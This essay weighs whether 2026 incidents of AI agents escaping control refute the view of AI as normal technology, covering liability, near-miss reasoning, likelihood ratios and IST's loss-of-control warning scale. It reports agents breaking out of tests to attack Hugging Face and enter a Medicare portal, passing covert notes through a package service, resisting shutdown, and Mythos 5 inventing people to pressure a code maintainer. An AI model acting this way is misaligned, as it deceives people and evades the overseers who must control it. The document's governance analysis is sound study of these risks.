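In their reply in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies run themselves. Both measures can apply before a product reaches the market, so the reply does not depend on slow adoption. If a chemical plant poisons a river during a trial run, its owner can be liable to the people downstream even though the plant has sold nothing. Hugging Face's position was similar.

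Officials have adopted much the same principle. Clayton said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers whose agents hack others during security tests should be liable for the harm. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California relies on its existing law against unfair competition and public nuisance, and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

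If California wins, it will show that ordinary law can apply to agents inside a laboratory. An injunction could matter more than damages, since it could require OpenAI to monitor its tests regardless of the financial cost of the harm.

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal broke no current Australian law, and the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia may now make it an offence to fail to prevent such behaviour.

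Liability also depends on victims knowing what happened and who did it, and most of the organisations that OpenAI notified could hardly have sued before they heard from it. A developer that searches its old logs thoroughly and reports everything therefore exposes itself to more lawsuits than one that doesn't look. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of the full set of incidents. Whether or not that allegation is fair, liability without a duty to report gives developers a reason to stay silent. Australia's planned law may weaken that incentive by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

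Organisational standards could take effect before anyone is harmed. The normal-technology authors think existing organisational norms would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they call such standards an important way to slow the frontier down. A standard might require that someone with authority over the whole research programme be told of every escape, so that on-call staff could not settle the matter alone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such a standard, but OpenAI wrote it and could withdraw it.

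Independent auditors would also have to check that companies follow the standards. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which can choose not to work with them again. Newsom's panel suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. These measures would make the normal-technology reply much stronger, but they would also require more government intervention than the word "normal" may suggest.

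### The record and the continuity hypothesis

The reviews of old logs at Anthropic and OpenAI come close to properly testing the continuity hypothesis's claim about visibility. They found long delays and little harm. Kapoor and Narayanan can cite the lack of serious harm, but in the Medicare and visa cases this was mainly because of what the agents were trying to do. One was looking for figures on medical spending, and the others were trying to finish a form. If an agent with a more dangerous goal had been in the Medicare portal for two months, OpenAI's monitoring at the time would have given no more warning.

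The evidence on response is better for the normal-technology view. Within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure from within the industry. OpenAI stopped profitable work, paid for more monitoring and changed the rule that had failed. In September it caught an escaping agent and stopped the run, which it had not done in June.

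That improvement may be partly an artifact of when the comparison was made. An incident from September that was public by November must have been detected within about two months, while one from April could have taken seven. Autumn incidents that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the comparison. A fair test would require checking again in the summer of 2027 for incidents from the autumn of 2026.

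In February 2026, months before these incidents came to light, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In August it paused some of its work even though it no longer had such a pledge. A defender of the normal-technology view can reasonably say that public pressure did more than the pledge would have.

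But the pledge was meant to apply before anything had gone wrong, whereas public pressure came only after the companies had disclosed break-ins. The record therefore moderately supports the claim that institutions respond to visible harm, but gives much less support to the claim that they will notice it in time. Under competitive pressure, one of the more cautious developers had already dropped a precaution in the early months of a quiet year, and no law adopted since the attack would prevent another developer from doing the same.

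## Which kinds of evidence should count

People can agree on every fact about the Hugging Face attack and still disagree about whether it shows that ordinary governance is failing, because they have different standards for evidence. Some accept contrived evaluations, others require at least a near-miss, and the strictest require an incident in ordinary use.

### Three rules

Someone who counts contrived evaluations can argue from two premises:

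1. An agent that breaks a rule in a simulation will probably break it at work too, if the work has the features that set off the behaviour.
2. Ordinary work sometimes has those features, such as an impossible task or an automatic reply that looks like permission.

If both are true, misconduct in a test should raise our estimate of misconduct at work. How much depends on how often "sometimes" is, which nobody has measured.

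The best objection is that researchers can tune a test until it produces the behaviour they are looking for. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a typical scenario makes a safe model misbehave 2% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If researchers choose one scenario in advance, the dangerous model is ten times as likely as the safe one to misbehave. But if they try 100 independent scenarios, the safe model has an 87% chance of misbehaving at least once, and the dangerous model almost certainly will. If they then publish only the most striking transcript, readers learn very little about whether the model is dangerous.

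This objection applies more to selective reporting than to testing. If the team published all 100 results, readers could easily distinguish roughly 20 failures from roughly two. AISI's simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra are better evidence than a single blackmail story because AISI reported rates across 100 scenarios and compared three models.

One argument for counting near-misses is that a serious accident usually needs several things to go wrong, and in a near-miss some of them do, with real staff and real defences. Chance or a remaining safeguard prevents the rest. If near-misses keep happening, that safeguard will eventually fail. Near-misses are also more common than disasters, so people can study them before the first disaster.

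But a near-miss can also show that safeguards work. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's July tests, it invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reports that a human maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code. Code review is meant to catch bad code in this way.

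We can only answer the objection case by case, by asking what prevented the harm. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, reserve the term "near miss" for good outcomes that depended on chance. By that narrower definition, the maintainer's refusal was not a near miss, and it is evidence for ordinary governance. The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case. The company's staff locked out the last of the agents, but many had stopped running the day before, for reasons nobody has explained.

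There is also a serious case for the strictest rule, that only deployment incidents count. The normal-technology view is about how a society copes with AI that people use, and tests leave out the insurers, courts and customers who do much of the coping. Part of the case is political. Narayanan has argued that governments lose legitimacy when they impose burdens because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Reasonable people would find it much harder to reject evidence that someone has actually been harmed.

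But waiting for harm in deployment may mean waiting too long, because institutions take years to build even after a clear warning. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes one such delay in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). In November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself onto about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. An emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, with four part-time staff, was announced five weeks later, but the wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. FAI welcomes the Hugging Face attack as another lesson that came with little harm, but doubts that we have nearly two decades to learn it.

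The strict rule also excludes the Hugging Face attack, since the agents were taking a test. A defender could repair the rule by counting any event with a real victim, whoever was running the agent. That is sensible, but it abandons the original requirement that an incident happen in ordinary use and counts incidents by their outcome instead.

### How much each result should move us

All three rules either count a result or exclude it. With a likelihood ratio, a result can count a little or a lot. Here the ratio is the probability of the result if ordinary governance will fail to contain AI agents, divided by its probability if governance will succeed.

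To update a belief, convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that ordinary governance will fail starts with odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A laboratory result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. Starting from the same 20%, a near-miss with a ratio of 3 would raise the probability to about 43%, and a lasting escape in deployment with a ratio of 20 would raise it to about 83%.

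Someone who thought a near-miss had a 60% chance of happening in a given year if governance is going to fail, and a 20% chance if it is going to hold, would give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Even a lasting escape would not make it certain that governance will fail, because an agent might run for months on rented computers but do little damage before the police found it.

The table applies each piece of evidence separately to three people who start from different beliefs.

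| Starting belief | After the laboratory result (1.5) | After the near-miss (3) | After the lasting escape (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 51% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 83% |
| 60% | 69% | 82% | 97% |

The near-miss raises the sceptic's estimate of the probability of failure from 5% to 14% and the pessimist's from 60% to 82%. Both have accepted the same evidence, given it the same weight and done the arithmetic correctly, yet they are now 68 percentage points apart instead of 55. The sceptic would need three independent near-misses of this strength to think failure more likely than not. Continued disagreement after the summer of 2026 therefore does not prove that either side is ignoring the facts.

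In practice, the two sides also disagree about the ratio. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to misbehave clumsily and people to correct them. If a developer caught an escaping agent within minutes and fixed the fault, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably give the event a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.5 would lower a 20% belief to 11%. The description of the event therefore has to include the response. For example, a break-in by agents at a company should get a different ratio if their developer took nine days to realise it had happened.

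### Why similar tests add so little

Multiplying the ratios of several results together is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, seeing one result does not change how probable the next one is. If five laboratory results were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be 7.6, enough to raise a belief from 20% to about 65%.

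Similar tests are not independent. If five teams use the same ambiguous instruction about shutting down, the first result shows that the instruction provokes resistance, so the other four results are likely whether governance will fail or hold. Each of those four should get a ratio that takes the earlier results into account, perhaps only 1.05. The combined ratio is then 1.8, which raises the 20% belief to 31%. For the same reason, the DeepMind team's 1,000 runs of one version of the shutdown test measured precisely how Gemini behaves in that version, but they don't count as 1,000 pieces of evidence about governance.

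The caution applies to near-misses too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the summer incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI shared three enabling conditions: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. The models came from only two developers. Anyone who learned from the Hugging Face attack that developers ran hacking tests this way should have been less surprised by the other incidents.

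An incident would be more informative if it broke the pattern, for example if an agent from a third developer attacked an outside company while doing bookkeeping, with its classifiers and monitoring switched on. Most of the excuses available in July would not apply.

### Changing one's mind and acting

People can want a precaution without believing that governance will fail. Suppose a precaution costs one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent. On average, it is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 5%. The person who starts at 20% should therefore take it before seeing any evidence. The sceptic, who starts at 5%, only breaks even at first but should take it after the near-miss. By then the sceptic is at 14% and the pessimist is at 82%, so they still expect very different futures, but both should take the precaution.

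Real precautions do not always work, which raises the bar:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × chance that the precaution works)

If the precaution worked half the time, it would be worth taking only at probabilities above 10%. If it worked every time but cost 12, as a long halt to training might, it would be worth taking only above 60%. The same belief can therefore justify monitoring every test but not a halt, and evidence too weak to support drastic policy may still support modest steps.

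In its February 2026 report *AI Loss of Control Risk*, IST claims that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should compel decision-makers to make it a security priority. The figure matches the break-even figure above only by coincidence, since IST does not derive it from costs and losses, and making something a priority is not a specific precaution with a price.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability. The break-even rule partly meets this objection, because a decision-maker needs to judge only whether the probability is above 5%. But when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, some can easily be above 5% and others below it. The objection is weakest against measures that are cheap and also produce information. Mandatory incident reports are the best example, since they would help both sides of the debate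 estimate the ratios they now have to guess.

### How nuclear power and aviation treat near-misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide how much near-misses should count. In 1978 an expert committee recommended that it analyse potentially significant "precursors" of accidents. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

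The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works. Federal rules require plant operators to report certain events. Each year a contractor fully reviews roughly 100 to 200 of these reports, checking them against a list of warning signs such as a loss of outside power. About 85% of all reports get no further analysis. For the rest, analysts assess the risk. In the harder cases, they adjust a computer model of that particular plant to match the event. They treat the equipment that failed as failed, estimate how likely the remaining equipment was to fail as well, and consider what the crew could have done to recover. They then calculate either the probability that the event would have damaged the reactor core or how much a fault raised that probability.

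The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage it calculates for the event is at least one in a million. At one in 1,000, the event becomes a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. In some of these events, nothing visibly went wrong. The NRC's list includes a fault it dates to April 1991 at the Shearon Harris plant, where damaged valves and drain lines would have diverted a large share of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor. The fault had lasted for a whole refuelling cycle, during which nobody needed the water. The NRC still calculated that it had added about six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

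The programme therefore counts near-misses in proportion to how close they came. This also answers a worry in the London School of Economics' *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) about reacting to every "weak signal". The NRC looks at weak signals but drops most of them quickly.

Airlines learn from near-misses less consistently. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied large US carriers from 1990 to 2007. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that the carriers learned from near-misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents. They were likely to miss the lesson when the kind of near-miss was unfamiliar or nobody thought it dangerous.

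The researchers also cite a month of data from equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground at airports. Two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and five times at Memphis. But Atlanta had far more traffic, so its rate was lower, at about one in 12,000 encounters compared with one in 3,300 at Memphis. No aircraft collided on the taxiways at either airport. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's close calls show that a collision is coming or that its controllers are skilled at handling aircraft close together. We can't tell from a count of near-misses, even when we know the total traffic, and nobody has recorded the equivalent total for agents.

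### When a near-miss reassures people

Experiments suggest that people tend to choose the comforting interpretation of a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly avoided failure. Participants rated the manager who had narrowly avoided failure about as highly as the successful one, and rated both very differently from the one who had failed.

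Further experiments tested whether this affects decisions. In one, everybody saw the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near-misses, as the study's online companion shows. People told about near-misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. An organisation can therefore become more willing to run a risk while its stated estimate of that risk stays the same.

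The industrial safety association AIHA reports in *Interpreting Near Misses* that people are "much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming". Georgetown University gives an example from aviation. In March 2000 the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. The aircraft broke through a metal fence at the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, and stopped near a petrol station.

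The effect of a near-miss depends on how people remember it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near-misses, which people remember as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost happened. Resilient near-misses make people less likely to prepare for the next hazard, while vulnerable ones make them more likely to.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a resilient version of what happened in 2026, in which people discovered the agents' behaviour while it had done comparatively little harm, whereas Christiano's comparison with an attempted takeover is a vulnerable version. The research does not show which is right about agents, but it gives people who find the resilient version convincing a reason to check whether they are relying more on the outcome than on what produced it.

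### Where agents differ from reactors and aircraft

The comparison with other industries holds best for the people involved. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and let the test continue, as the experiments would lead us to expect when a warning has so far had no bad consequences. The finding about airlines also fits, because in June agents leaving each other notes on a package service was not a recognised kind of danger. Like the fault at Shearon Harris, the weakness in the package service was worth measuring before it had any consequences.

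Near-miss counts are also hard to compare between organisations in both cases. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News) describes a study of NASA in which people recognised more near-misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. A similar effect may explain Anthropic's large share of METR's catalogue.

The comparison is weaker for the technology itself. The NRC can say "six in 1,000" because engineers have a model of each plant that includes its pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has an equivalent model of an AI agent and the network around it, so any figure for how close the July attack came to catastrophe would be a guess.

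Unlike a pump, an agent can also look for weaknesses that another agent has left. Suppose three safeguards remain after an escape and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But an agent that steals an administrator's password to get past one safeguard may be able to use it on the other two, which raises the chance to closer to one in ten. OpenAI's agents looked for such openings and told each other about them. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would therefore underestimate the danger, perhaps badly.

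Agents also change much faster than nuclear plants. As of 2024, the latest event on the NRC's list of significant precursors dated from 2002, and decades of reports on similar plants allow the NRC to test for trends. AI developers release new models every few months, so a record of how last year's agents failed goes out of date quickly. The comparison with airlines is even less favorable, because airlines learned from kinds of near-miss that had previously caused accidents, and no escaped agent has yet caused an accident that would identify which near-misses to track.

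Agents are easier to study than reactors in that researchers can turn a near-miss into a controlled experiment, as AISI did with Mythos 5's attempted attack. This makes the near-miss more valuable as evidence if the developer keeps the records and lets outsiders use them.

### Warning levels for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (IST, 2026) adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, a documented case of that behaviour. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift away from safe behaviour over time, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal that only looked like the intended one during training. Documented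 cases are used in a scale, which this table shortens.

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
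| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

The schema also marks the point beyond which people can no longer return systems to a safe state without destructive measures, which is close to what "escape threshold" means. IST's *Q&A* on the framework describes the levels as a way for policymakers to recognise when to pause and assess the situation before the risk grows.

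The scale is a reasonable compromise between the three rules. Laboratory results count, but in IST's short version of the levels, no number of them alone can raise the warning above Level 2. This prevents people from adding up similar test results until they appear to prove an emergency.

In February, IST took no formal position on which level the world had reached. In August it placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2, because the behaviour had spread from test environments to real systems and the cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. This rating is hard to reconcile with the full schema, which lists two indicators in the same system among the signs of Level 3 and three in a single case among the signs of Level 4. IST found three in Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition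 of resources. IST may have held back because the incidents happened during tests, but a warning system should settle such questions in advance, because otherwise people will choose the level that suits the view they already hold.

Other terms in the debate are unsettled too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that policymakers lack a shared understanding of "loss of control" that they can act on, and has proposed its own taxonomy.

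A more important weakness for the dispute over ordinary governance is that Levels 1 to 4 mostly describe what agents do and how often. Whether people can correct the agents becomes decisive only at Level 5. Two incidents could therefore get the same level even if one developer stopped its agents in ten minutes and the other took two months to notice.

### Sorting incidents by setting and outcome

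It is simpler to sort each case by where it happened and whether people regained control. The "developer-run" setting covers tests and training runs in which agents can reach real systems. An outcome of "none" means the agent did not get past its limits, and "contained" means it did, but people stopped it or the activity ended. "Lasting" means people could not regain control, or could not repair serious harm that reached well beyond the agent's own user.

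| Setting | None | Contained | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Gemini 2.5 Pro, which allowed every shutdown once its instructions were clear | GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation | Empty, since researchers can always end the simulation |
| Developer-run | Earlier OpenAI models, which met the same obstacle as the July agents and gave up | The attack on Hugging Face | No known case |
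| Everyday use | Summer Yue's agent during its weeks on a test inbox | The same agent on her main inbox | No known case |

The Institute for Security and Technology reports the case of the earlier OpenAI models from OpenAI's own disclosure. It belongs in the grid because evidence should include occasions when agents behaved acceptably. Recording only misconduct is selective in the same way as publishing only the most striking transcript. The case also gives reason for concern, because later models persisted where the earlier ones had given up.

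The grid shows what is wrong with each rule. Counting only deployment incidents limits the evidence to the bottom row and leaves out the attack on Hugging Face, the largest known case. If every contrived evaluation counts, the top row can fill with hundreds of similar results, none of which could involve a lasting escape. Evidence should get more weight from left to right, because the outcome is the best evidence of whether institutions can cope. Weight should usually also increase from top to bottom, since victims, insurers and courts can respond only to real events.

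Cases in which developers run the agents themselves deserve an exception, because they involve the newest agents, often without the safeguards that customers get. Everyday cases have so far mostly involved less capable agents and minor harm. A contained attack that an agent launches from its developer's computers should therefore count for more than a contained error in a user's inbox, even though only the error is a deployment incident.

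The two cells marked "no known case" support the normal-technology view only to the extent that somebody has searched for such cases, and the searches so far would probably have missed a hidden copy of a model. The middle column also groups very different responses. The agent that queried an outside chatbot in September belongs in the same cell as the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI itself noticed that agent and stopped the run. Anyone who fills in the grid should therefore also record who or what ended each incident and how long that took.
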